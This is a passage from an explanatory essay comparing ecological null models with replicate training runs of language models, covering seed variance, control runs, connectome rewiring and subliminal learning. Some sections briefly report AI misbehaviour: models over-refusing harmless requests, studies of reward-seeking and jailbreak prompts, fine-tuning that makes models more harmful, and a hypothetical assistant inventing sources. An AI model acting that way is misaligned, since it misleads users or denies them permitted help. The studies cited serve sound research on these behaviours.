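Part of the disagreement comes from details of the definitions. Mariani, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Nestedness in complex networks*, describe two pollinators that visit 24 and 25 plants and share 18. This pair adds 18/24, or 0.75, to the NODF sum. If an observer then sees the first pollinator on one more plant, both totals are 25 and the pair adds 0, because NODF counts pairs with equal totals as 0.

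The choice of metric also changes how common nestedness appears to be. Ulrich and Gotelli (2013) tested 471 real matrices with row and column totals fixed. Only seven (1.5%) were nested by NODF, compared with about a fifth by discrepancy.

### Testing a method on artificial matrices

Nobody knows how much structure real data contain, so ecologists can't use them to tell which method is right. They instead test methods on artificial matrices with a known amount of structure. They use random matrices to measure how often a method finds a pattern by mistake, and structured ones to measure how often it misses a pattern.

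A random matrix used to test a null model should resemble real data in everything except the feature under test. Ulrich and Gotelli (2010), in *Null model analysis of species associations using abundance data*, compare three ways to make one. Gotelli's original method reshuffled a real matrix, which ties the result to one dataset and can favour a null model that shuffles in the same way. A second method simulates colonisation and extinction without competition, but the result depends on the details of the simulation. The third method, which they used for their own tests, draws the abundance of each species from a lognormal distribution, in which a few species are very common and most are rare, and then places individuals independently of other species.

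To make structured matrices, Gotelli scrambled a perfect pattern, which he compares to swapping two cards at a time in a new pack until nobody can recognise the original order. Ulrich and Gotelli instead started from a random matrix and added segregated or aggregated pairs of species. This addresses Diamond and Gilpin's complaint about dilution, because it shows how many competing pairs must be present before a method detects them.

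Ulrich and Gotelli compared 14 null models for counts of individuals of each species at each site. They discarded the models with too many Type I errors, then compared the power of the rest. The best model kept the total number of individuals per species and per site but let the number of species per site vary. The constraints that work best for presence–absence data may therefore not work best for counts.

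Their 2013 study found a weakness in the most widely used combination, the C-score with both totals fixed. One set of artificial matrices included 100 with segregated pairs of species and 100 with aggregated pairs. The test reported significant segregation in 75 of the segregated matrices and 89 of the aggregated ones. In a second set, the figures were 98 and 99. The test also rejected the null hypothesis for 34% and 23% of one kind of random matrix, in which some species were much more common than others, compared with an expected 5%.

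Aggregation can raise the C-score. Suppose species A and B live only on sites 1 to 3, and species C and D live only on sites 4 to 6. The pairs A–B and C–D each contribute 0, and the other four pairs each contribute 3 × 3 = 9, so the C-score is 36/6 = 6. Of the 1,860 matrices with the same row and column totals, only 60 score 6 and none scores higher, so the tail probability is 0.03. A tester would report segregation, even though A and B always occur together, as do C and D.

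If a null model fixes the number of species at each site, the number of shared sites summed over all pairs of species is the same in every randomised matrix. This is because a site with T species adds T(T − 1)/2 to the sum, whichever species live there. So if some pairs share fewer sites, others must share more.

The problem also appears in real data. Of the 471 published matrices, 138 had a significantly unusual C-score and 107 had a significantly unusual score on a measure of aggregation. By the usual interpretation, 65 matrices were both significantly segregated and significantly aggregated. Ulrich and Gotelli concluded that this casts doubt on earlier findings of segregation across whole matrices, which would include Gotelli's result for the finches. The finches still depart from independent placement, but we cannot tell from their C-score alone that avoidance is the main pattern.

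The C-score is easier to interpret for a single pair of species. Ulrich and Gotelli cite their earlier analysis of individual pairs, in which segregated pairs outnumbered aggregated ones by about four to one, so the older conclusion seems to hold for those data. But testing many pairs separately can produce false positives. Fifty species form 1,225 pairs, and about 12 would be significant at the 1% level even if all species were independent.

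A low error rate on artificial data is reassuring only if the real data could have arisen in a similar way. Some models of competition produce matrices that look random, and a model without competition can produce segregated ones if species spread only to nearby sites.

### Exact and average constraints

A null model can fix a total exactly or on average. If a plant has five known pollinators, an exact ("hard") constraint gives it five in every randomised matrix. An average ("soft") constraint allows three in one matrix and six in another, as long as the mean over the null ensemble is five.

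Gotelli's proportional models resemble constraints on averages but do not always preserve the averages. In the worked example, each record has a 12% chance of landing in the cell for species A on site 2, so ten independent placements would put 1.2 records there on average. The cell can hold only one, so the program moves the excess elsewhere, which makes the simulated species and sites more equal than the real ones.

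Caruso, Clemente and colleagues (2021), in *Fluctuating ecological networks*, describe a method from statistical physics that preserves the averages exactly. It gives every possible matrix E a probability P(E) and chooses the probabilities that maximise the entropy,

S = −Σ P(E) ln P(E),

while keeping the average totals equal to the observed ones. Entropy measures uncertainty, so this choice assumes as little as possible beyond the totals. For presence–absence data, the solution fills each cell independently, and the probability that species i lives on site j is

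pᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + exp(aᵢ + bⱼ)),

where the program adjusts one number aᵢ for each species and one number bⱼ for each site until all the averages match.

The two kinds of constraint can give opposite results. In the example of four species and six sites, one arrangement with the same totals has every pair of species sharing exactly one site. Its C-score is 4, the lowest possible with exact constraints, and 39% of the 1,860 matrices have the same score. With average constraints, every cell is filled with probability 1/2, because all species have equal totals and so do all sites. The mean C-score is then 1.88 and the standard deviation 0.86, so the arrangement is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The results differ because the arrangement has exactly two species on every site. Exact constraints build this regularity into every random matrix, so it can count as evidence of structure only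 under average constraints.

Caruso and colleagues found a similar reversal in a real network of plants and pollinators. NODF differed significantly from the null model with average constraints, but networks randomised with exact constraints reproduced it well. For two other metrics, the network was typical under average constraints and very unusual under exact ones. Bruno, Saracco and colleagues (2020) found in *The ambiguity of nestedness under soft and hard constraints* that different measures of nestedness can be negatively correlated under exact constraints but positively correlated under average ones.

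Caruso and colleagues favour average constraints because observed totals contain errors and change over time. A pollinator may visit ten plants in one season and seven in the next, and an observer may miss some visits. This argument is good for a brief survey of a changing network but weaker for the West Indian finches, because ornithologists have surveyed those islands thoroughly for a century and the totals are unlikely to be far wrong. Caruso and colleagues also argue that average constraints are easier to sample without bias, although ecologists already have reliable methods for sampling presence–absence matrices of moderate size with exact totals.

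## What stays the same when a language model is trained again

An ecologist can randomise a matrix a thousand times with very little computation, but each replicate run of a language model requires training the model in full. Most of what researchers know about run-to-run variation in pretraining therefore comes from a few sets of replicate runs of models that are small by current standards.

### The available sets

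The first large set of replicate runs used BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in masked words. Thousands of papers had studied BERT, most of them using the same few released copies. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) argued that findings about a released model may not hold for the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 new copies with different initialisations and data orders, each of which took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the new copies, but it beat all 25 on one task and scored below them on a question-answering test. Some of that difference may come from the training data, because the original data were unavailable and the team used a newer version.

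PolyPythias, the set by van der Wal and colleagues, consists of models that generate text. Each run takes 143,000 training steps on about 300 billion tokens of English, and the team released 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) also varied the training data, with three runs for each of 25 corpora at each of 14 model sizes. The largest replicated models in this group come from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which used ten models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens.

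| Set | Runs per recipe | Model sizes (parameters) | What differs between runs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | One size, BERT-Base | Initialisation and data order | Does not generate text; intermediate checkpoints for only five runs |
| PolyPythias | 10 | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | Initialisation and data order | Nothing larger than 410M |
| DataDecide | 3 | 14 sizes from 4M to 1B | Initialisation and data order | Below 1B, the second and third runs stop after 25% of the training |
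| Madaan and colleagues | 10 | 7B | Initialisation only | Models not released |

Outside researchers can therefore study many runs of a very small model or three complete runs of a billion-parameter model. They should check that the files differ, since *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports Pythia checkpoints with different labels but identical weights.

### Similar scores, different answers

In PolyPythias, models of the same size reached nearly the same accuracy, with two exceptions among the 50 runs. This similarity is uninformative on four of the eight benchmarks, because every model did about as well as random guessing on them.

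The 7-billion-parameter runs had similarly close scores. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, they averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The standard deviation was 0.8 points on ARC-Challenge, which has 1,165 questions, and 2.2 points on COPA, which has only 100. Scores can vary more between runs with other training recipes. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points on most tasks for some of their corpora.

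Two models can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two sets of answers for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer and pₑ is the share expected if each model kept its overall preferences among the options but chose independently. Kappa is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement.

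Agreement between each run and the original run of the same size, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The runs still have a lot in common. If two runs each answered 60% of such questions correctly and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only 41%, for a kappa of 0.22.

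Accuracy was only starting to rise at step 1,000, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak came from all the models settling on the same wrong default answers. The peak therefore doesn't show that the runs had learned the same things by then.

Madaan and colleagues recommend replacing accuracy with the probability that a model assigns to an answer, which changes smoothly where accuracy jumps. The mean of this score divided by its standard deviation across runs is about eight times as high as for accuracy, both on ARC-Challenge and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Much of that advantage arises because the mean includes the score expected from guessing. When that chance score is subtracted from the mean, the ratio on ARC-Challenge is about 26 for probability and 17 for accuracy, and on PIQA the ratio for accuracy is at least as high as for probability.

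### Learning phases and outliers

The PolyPythias runs also learned things in the same order and at similar times. Benchmark accuracy began to improve around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations became much better at recovering grammatical and semantic information, such as parts of speech. These learning curves had nearly the same shape at every model size.

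Van der Wal and colleagues looked for phases in the parameters themselves by fitting a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. The 160M runs all left the first state at about step 2,000 and entered the last at step 100,000 ± 1,600. The timing varied much more among the 410M runs, which left the first state at step 18,000 ± 22,600 even with the two outliers excluded.

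Some of this regularity may come from the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. The models' internal representations changed fastest around step 2,000, just when the learning rate reached its maximum. Because every run used the same schedule, comparing the runs cannot separate its effect from other causes.

Van der Wal and colleagues flagged any run whose final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. They found only two such outliers, the 410M runs with seeds 3 and 4. Both had loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the training loss. Their parameters departed from the usual sequence of states long before their benchmark scores fell, but this was little use as an early warning because predicting the final score reliably required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

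A researcher who had trained only one of those two models would have had a misleading picture of the recipe. Ten runs are too few to tell how often this happens, because two failures in ten are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The same rule can't detect such failures in a set of only three runs, where no value can lie more than 1.15 standard deviations from the mean. A threshold of two standard deviations would therefore never flag anything in DataDecide.

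### The spread in bias scores

Gender-bias scores varied much more across the PolyPythias runs than accuracy did. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that this variation comes from unreliable benchmarks, with too few or poorly written test items, and not from real differences in bias between the models. They did not test this explanation, although it could be tested on the existing models.

One test is to split the items of a bias benchmark into two random halves and score every run on both, as Jordan did with image classifiers. If the spread between runs comes from having too few items, a run that looks biased on one half should look average on the other. If the same runs score high on both halves, the differences between runs are real. With only ten runs, the correlation between the halves would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Standardising the scores within each model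 size and pooling all 50 runs would give a much stronger test.

A correlation between the halves would still not prove that the runs differ in bias, because badly written items can consistently measure something else, such as a preference for shorter sentences. The next step would be to check whether the runs that look most biased on one benchmark also look most biased on another with different wording. Van der Wal and colleagues already ran two such benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and Simple Co-occurrence Bias, on every model, so this would need no further training.

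### How predictions diverge during training

Kappa compares only the models' final choices. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that runs assign to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models p and q in a given context is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)),

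summed over every possible next token s. It is 0 if the models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both models prefer the same token, so a comparison of their choices would find no difference, but the divergence is 0.23. (It is 0.31 with the models in the opposite order.) Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as the negative of the average divergence over pairs of runs and over contexts.

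They applied this measure to five PolyPythias runs at each size, using 4,662 tokens of text held out from training, and found four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | What happens to the runs' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | All runs give every token about the same probability, as they did at the start |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | The runs become very similar as they learn how common each token is, regardless of context |
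| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | The runs start to use context, each in a different way |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Larger models slowly become more alike again; the smallest barely do |

The models' loss fell throughout, including during the third phase, so the runs got better at predicting the training text while their predictions grew less alike. Both can happen because there are many ways to be partly right about which word comes next. Two runs that have learned only word frequencies make similar predictions.

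The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. Larger ones reconverged faster, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. Their five 410M runs include seed 3, one of the two outliers, which probably makes the largest models look less alike than they normally are. This would strengthen the finding about size, although they tested no models larger than 410M.

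Reconvergence began when induction heads appeared. These are components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. They may help to stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two events coincided. The learning rate also stopped rising at about that time, and Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that its early rise may have affected the phases.

By the end of training, runs made similar predictions for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of". Their predictions differed more for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare tokens they differed more than before training began. An average over ordinary text can hide this because most of the words are common. The same general pattern appeared in a grammar test and, for the later phases, in the MultiBERTs, so it is not limited to one measure or one kind of model.

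### Jordan's argument that the variance is mostly harmless

Jordan argues that differences in test accuracy between runs are unavoidable and, for standard training, reflect little difference in how good the models are. The argument begins with the 60,000 image classifiers, where the quarter that scored best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points.

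Jordan explains this by proposing that runs make independent errors: knowing that a run misclassified one image says nothing about whether it misclassified another. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 22.0%, should get both right, and 21.8% did. Under this assumption, the variance of test accuracy across runs is

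(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i. This closely matched the variance that Jordan observed.

Independent errors cancel out over a large enough test. Any variance beyond the formula's value must therefore come from runs that are better or worse on many images at once. Jordan estimates the true variance in quality by subtracting the formula's value from the observed variance and multiplying the result by n/(n − 1). This gave the estimate of 0.03 points for the fully trained classifiers, which went through the training images 64 times. After only four passes, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points and the standard deviation on the test set was 0.56 points, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences in quality between runs.

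The claim that variance is unavoidable rests on calibration. If 30% of runs label an image "cat", then about 30% of such images really are cats. Take a task with two classes and an image that a share q of the runs label "cat". With calibration, the image is a cat with probability q, so the average error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q). The variance of a single run's answer is q(1 − q), exactly half of that. Averaged over a test of n images, the variance between runs is therefore at least

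average error rate/(2n).

With a 10% error rate and 1,000 images, the standard deviation must be at least 0.7 points, even if every run is equally good overall. Calibrated runs could avoid this variation only by making no errors. The formula predicted the variance very accurately across 511 two-class tasks that Jordan built from the same image collection.

Language models do not always fit this formula. PIQA has 1,838 two-option questions, and the ten 7-billion-parameter runs averaged 76.9% on it, so their scores should have a standard deviation of at least 0.79 points. Madaan and colleagues measured 0.39 points. The runs must have made many of the same mistakes, so the share of runs choosing an answer was not a good guide to whether it was right. The runs also saw the training data in the same order, which may have made them more alike.

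Jordan's conclusion has other limits. Most developers show a language model each text only once or a few times, so its training may be closer to the short runs in which real differences remained. Fine-tuning can also be unstable. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the true standard deviation was 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller version.

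"Harmless" also refers only to average accuracy. Two runs that each get a different 10% of cases wrong are equally accurate, but the difference matters to anyone who needs to know which cases will fail.

The true variance is small for test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images. Jordan estimated a true standard deviation of 0.03 points on these ordinary test images, but 0.18 to 0.26 points on three collections of sketches, artistic renderings and objects in unusual positions.

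### Differences outside the training distribution

Runs can differ far more than this when the training data don't determine what a model should do in a new situation. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to label sequences of brackets as true or false. The true examples were properly nested, like (()), and the false ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or simply by counting. The researchers then tested the models on sequences like ))((, which have equal numbers in the wrong order. A model accepts all of these if it counts and rejects them all if it checks nesting.

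Every model was at least 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind as those in training. On the wrongly ordered sequences, 66 models accepted every one and so scored 0%, while 28 scored at least 90%.

Much of this difference came from the recipe. The 270 models cover 18 recipes with 15 runs each, and 61 of the 66 pure counters had only one layer. But runs of the same recipe also differed. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), 18 judged the new sequences by their first bracket alone and the rest counted. Changing only the initialisation or only the data order often moved a model's score by at least 10 points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

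Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found the same in a language task and showed that the training data determine how much the runs differ. They trained models to turn statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a correct question, a model must move the main verb's "does" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, would wrongly move "doesn't". The question examples in training fitted both rules, but the researchers also trained the models to copy other sentences and varied the kinds of sentences used.

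They trained 50 runs on each mixture, and all reached 100% accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences. When none of the copied sentences had a clause in the middle, as in the unicorn example, none of the 50 runs learned the correct rule. When all of them did, most runs learned it. With certain mixtures of the two kinds, some runs settled on the correct rule and scored near 100% on the new sentences, some settled on the simple rule and scored near 0%, and others kept switching between the two rules during training.

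Jordan's reasoning fails here because the errors are not independent. A run that follows the wrong rule gets almost every test sentence wrong, so its score on one half of the test would predict its score on the other almost perfectly. If half the runs score 0% and half score 100%, the standard deviation is 50 points however long the test is, and no run scores near the average of 50%.

These are tiny models trained on artificial tasks, which were designed so that two rules would fit the training data equally well. Ordinary training text contains many more clues, and the much smaller differences on Jordan's sketches and renderings suggest that runs diverge less when the familiar examples are still informative about the new ones. But the problem also occurs outside toy tasks, as *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* shows with 278 models that had similar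 pretraining loss. Equal scores on familiar data are therefore weak evidence that two runs will behave alike on unfamiliar data.

### Which behaviours replicate

When a training recipe has a large effect, repeat runs usually show an effect in the same direction. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning could strengthen or weaken a small model's preference between verb constructions. Across five seeds, text meant to strengthen the preference had a measured effect of +0.66 to +0.84, and text meant to weaken it had an effect of −0.38 to −0.49. Control text had an effect close to zero. The strengthening effect averaged about ten times its standard deviation across runs, so a single run would have been enough to find it.

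The size of an effect is often less stable than its direction. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful in every run. But in the most variable case, five runs of the same recipe had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. These scores are good evidence that the recipe makes models less safe, but they vary too much to rank it reliably against another recipe that scored 0.78 in a single run.

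Averages over many tasks also replicate well. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested whether models benefit from training on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. The average benchmark score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three seeds. But the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the scores of models without the extra stage varied by 1.6 points. An effect smaller than the differences between ordinary runs can easily change sign.

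Statistical significance within each run does not protect against this. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three models by reinforcement learning to maximise accuracy and measured a form of behavioural dependence in each. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and each was statistically significant against its own run's controls. Like the test of the company's two models in the opening example, these tests did not account for variation between runs.

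Some measures of refusal vary more between seeds than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with two seeds for each of three recipes. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds at the same stage of training. The rate of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) differed by up to 8 points on one test. That test consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so many of them are probably close to the model's threshold for refusing, where a small change can reverse the answer.

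Some behavioural rates are stable even when the training examples change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned one model five times, each time on a different sample of synthetic documents, and measured how often the resulting models preferred one programming style over another. The rates were very close, although each came from only 200 to 245 answers. This result comes from one setting on one model, and the study did not vary the seed separately.

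A rate can also stay stable while the individual cases change, much as accuracy did in PolyPythias. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They found that the training data matter most for how often such prompts succeed, while the pretraining run matters most for which prompts succeed.

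## Why variation across seeds is not itself a null model

Replicate runs and null models are easy to confuse because both supply a reference distribution. A null ensemble shows what a process would produce without some mechanism, such as competition between birds, whereas replicate runs keep every mechanism and show whether the same training recipe would produce the same result again. A behaviour that is typical of its replicate runs can therefore still have a definite cause.

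### A behaviour at 30% in ten runs

Suppose the company from the opening example trains ten models with one recipe, and the models invent sources in 27% to 33% of their answers, with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A model at 30% has a standardised effect size of 0 against this distribution, which means only that it resembles the others. In an ecological null model, a value of 0 would mean that chance and the constraints are enough to explain the pattern. Here the behaviour is systematic, because ten different sets of random choices all led to it.

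An extreme value also means something different among seeds than it does in a null ensemble. An archipelago far outside its null ensemble has some structure that the null model lacks. A model that invents sources in 45% of its answers, about eight standard deviations above the other runs, probably came from an unlucky training run, like the two PolyPythia models with loss spikes.

To find out where the 30% comes from, the company needs control runs, which leave out the suspected source and keep the rest of the recipe as similar as possible. Suppose it suspects a set of post-training conversations in which the assistant cites books that do not exist. It replaces them with similar conversations that cite real books and trains ten more models. If the new models invent sources in about 5% of their answers, the original conversations raise the rate by about 25 points. Chance is a very unlikely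 explanation if the two groups' rates do not overlap, because a random division of the twenty models would have a 1 in 184,756 probability of putting the ten highest rates in the original group.

If the control runs also reach 30%, the conversations are not necessary for the behaviour, and the company should look at the rest of the recipe or the wording of its test. The conversations could still contribute. If they and some of the pretraining text are each enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one of the two leaves the rate unchanged.

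### Four possible results

A full test compares the runs with control runs and also with one another. The two comparisons can come out in four ways:

| | Similar in every replicate run | Present in only some replicate runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Beyond the control runs** | The removed source reliably produces the behaviour | The removed source makes the behaviour possible or more likely, but chance in each run decides whether it appears |
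| **Within the range of the control runs** | The recipe reliably produces the behaviour, but probably through something the control runs share, such as the architecture, the remaining data or the test | There is no evidence that the source matters, and ordinary variation between runs may explain the result |

The fine-tuning study on verb constructions belongs in the top left cell. Text meant to strengthen a preference strengthened it in all five seeds, while control text had almost no effect.

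Qin and colleagues' models, which learned to turn statements into questions, belong in the top right. They could learn the correct rule only if the training data included certain sentences, and with some data mixtures the random choices determined which runs learned it.

An average can hide a split between runs. If six of the company's ten models invented sources in 50% of their answers and four never did, the mean would still be 30%. If none of ten control runs ever invented a source, there would still be good evidence that the conversations caused the problem, since all six affected models would fall in the original group by chance only about 0.5% of the time. But the company could not predict whether its next run would produce a model that invents sources.

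The bottom left cell is the easiest to misread, because a behaviour that appears in every run looks like a finding about the data the researcher had in mind. The bottom right cell includes the effect of artificial bracket sequences on a grammar test, which was smaller than the differences between ordinary runs. A result can also fall in either bottom cell because there were too few control runs to detect a real difference.

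### Between a statistical test and the process itself

Gotelli and Ulrich rank the models that ecologists test against by realism. Statistical null hypotheses are the least realistic and take the reference distribution from a formula such as the normal distribution. Null models are in the middle, because they start from the observed data but do not describe how the pattern arose. Mechanistic models are the most realistic and generate patterns from births, deaths, migration and other processes.

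In 1983 the ecologist Joan Roughgarden argued that a null hypothesis meant to describe a world without competition should be a model of a random process in which species colonise islands and die out but do not compete. A shuffled matrix only imitates the outcome of such a process.

The best-known model of this kind is the neutral theory of biodiversity, which gives every individual of every species the same chances of reproducing, dying, migrating and founding a new species. Gotelli and McGill, in *Null versus neutral models*, explain that it is hard to use as a null hypothesis because its migration and speciation rates can almost never be measured directly. Ecologists usually choose the values that fit the data best, which makes the model hard to reject even when it is wrong. When one study estimated some of the values independently, the average tropical tree species in the resulting model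 died out after nine generations.

Ecologists randomise their data because they usually cannot rerun an archipelago and do not know enough to simulate one. The trainer of a language model has the complete program and, given enough computing power, can run it again with one part removed as a control. Gotelli and McGill describe Graham Bell's distinction between statistical null hypotheses, which apply randomness to existing data, and dynamic null hypotheses, which put the randomness inside a model of the process. Control runs are dynamic nulls and meet Roughgarden's demand without requiring guessed rates, although control data can also have flaws.

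Replicate runs lie beyond the mechanistic end of the spectrum because they repeat the whole process and leave no mechanism out. The ecological equivalent would be to empty the Bismarck Archipelago and let the same birds colonise it ten more times. We would learn how much the outcome depends on chance, but not what competition does, because the birds would compete every time.

Replicate runs do provide a direct measure of chance variation, which Gotelli and McGill find missing in ecology. Evolutionary biologists can measure how fast DNA changes by chance at positions where a change does not affect the resulting protein, and then look for faster change elsewhere. Ecologists have no comparable measure of random change in communities. In model training, the measure is the variance between runs, and an effect of the data has to be distinguishable from it.

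### Rewired fly brains

Two studies from 2026 combined null models with replicate runs. In both, researchers built artificial networks from the connectome of a fruit fly, a map of its neurons and their connections, and tested whether the real wiring works better than randomised wiring. Researchers can rewire such a network the way ecologists shuffle a matrix. Each neuron's degree, the number of connections into and out of it, corresponds to the matrix's row and column totals.

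Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a model of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, to detect the direction of a moving edge. The first comparison between the real wiring and a random network started both from parameters already trained on the real wiring, which put the random network at a disadvantage. After five training steps, the loss was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring, and the neurons in the real network were about a third as active. The difference in loss disappeared when both networks started from the same fresh initialisation.

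In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. Park evolved the brains of simulated foraging insects for 600 generations in four environments, with ten seeds. By the end, populations that started with the real wiring were less fit than those that started with randomised wiring. The gap nearly disappeared when the randomisation left the connections at the edges of the network unchanged.

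| Study | Randomised wiring | What it keeps | Result for the real wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhiman | Random, with parameters trained on the real wiring | Numbers of neurons, connections and self-connections | Loss lower by 0.184, activity lower by 1.206 |
| Dhiman | Random, with a shared fresh initialisation | The same | Loss higher by 0.002, activity lower by 0.032 |
| Dhiman | Degree-preserving swaps, with a shared fresh initialisation | Also every neuron's incoming and outgoing connections | Loss lower by 0.002, activity higher by 0.011 |
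| Park | Shuffled targets | Outgoing connections and their strengths | Fitness lower by 0.22 |
| Park | Degree-preserving swaps | Incoming and outgoing connections | Fitness lower by 0.20 |
| Park | Shuffled targets in the interior only | Also all connections from the senses and to the motor neurons | Fitness lower by 0.07 |
| Park | Degree-preserving swaps in the interior only | Also all connections from the senses and to the motor neurons | Fitness higher by 0.002 |

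Dhiman credits the degree-preserving null with removing the difference in activity, but the table shows that the shared initialisation had already removed about 97% of it. Each rewired network also kept at least a million of the original 1.5 million connections, because it was made with 250,000 swaps that each moved two connections. As in ecology, a null ensemble that still resembles the observed data can hide a real effect. This does not affect the result for loss, because the fully random network also matched the real one once the initialisation was the same.

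For the last comparison, Dhiman trained five rewired networks with three seeds each, which separates variation due to the particular rewiring from variation due to the training run. The average difference in loss, 0.0017, was well below the standard deviation of about 0.006 in either group. These results cover only the first five or ten training steps, so the wiring could still matter later.

Park also explains why the standard nulls did so well. In the real fly, only 0.012% of the smell receptors' output goes directly to the neurons that control movement. Randomisation raised this to more than 10%, which gave the simulated insects a short route from smelling food to moving towards it. The degree-preserving null kept each neuron's number of connections but still changed a feature that mattered for the task.

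Park tested this explanation by adding such shortcuts to the real wiring. Fitness rose in all ten seeds, by 0.44 on average. Another version rewired the same boundary connections without creating shortcuts, and its fitness stayed within 0.01 of the original. This is much stronger evidence about the cause than the comparison with randomised networks alone, because the two rewired versions differed mainly in the shortcuts.

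Running more seeds corrected a different mistake. In one of the four environments, networks with a shuffled interior were ahead of the real wiring by 0.26 after ten seeds. In ten new seeds, the real wiring was slightly ahead. Even with a well-chosen null model, too few runs had given a misleading result. Park's main results concern only fitness at the end of evolution. Fitness averaged over all 600 generations did not differ detectably between the real wiring and any of the nulls.

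### Counting models that beat every control

Researchers can also apply randomisation to the results of training runs. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output is unrelated to the trait. They fine-tuned "teacher" models to prefer a certain animal and had them write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned "student" models on the numbers and measured how likely the students were to name that animal as their favourite. Control students learned from numbers written by the same base model before it acquired the preference.

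Earlier work suggested that the preference passes only between models with the same initialisation. Tang and colleagues tested whether it ever passes between models with different initialisations. Because an average over their many training settings could hide an effect that appears in only a few, they counted exceedances, which are students that named the animal with a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of base models and the same animal.

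Some students will exceed every control by luck. With 30 controls and no effect, each student has about a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding them all, so 6,000 students would produce roughly 190 exceedances. To get a more exact reference distribution, Tang and colleagues shuffled the control labels among runs that shared a pair of base models and student training settings. Each such group had one control, and they randomly chose which run to label as the control. They repeated the shuffle 20,000 times, each time recalculating the highest control value and the number of exceedances.

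| Student's base model compared with the teacher's | Students | Exceedances | 95th percentile under shuffling | Median lead over the matched control among exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 6,000 | 5,806 | 258 | 35.3 points |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 12,120 | 5,730 | 383 | 6.0 points |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 6,000 | 957 | 264 | 1.9 points |
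| Both different | 26,879 | 5,010 | 586 | 0.8 points |

The shuffling keeps every measured probability, every pair of models and every set of student settings. It removes only the link between a student's result and the kind of teacher it had. The null hypothesis is therefore that the teacher's preference makes no difference, and Tang and colleagues rejected it in all four cases. The preference can pass to the student without a shared initialisation, though the effect is much larger with one.

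The students differed in their teachers and training settings as well as their random choices, so the counts do not show how often repeating one recipe would give the same result. The 19% of exceedances in the last row, for example, is not the success rate of any single recipe. Estimating that rate would require repeating one set of settings with new seeds.

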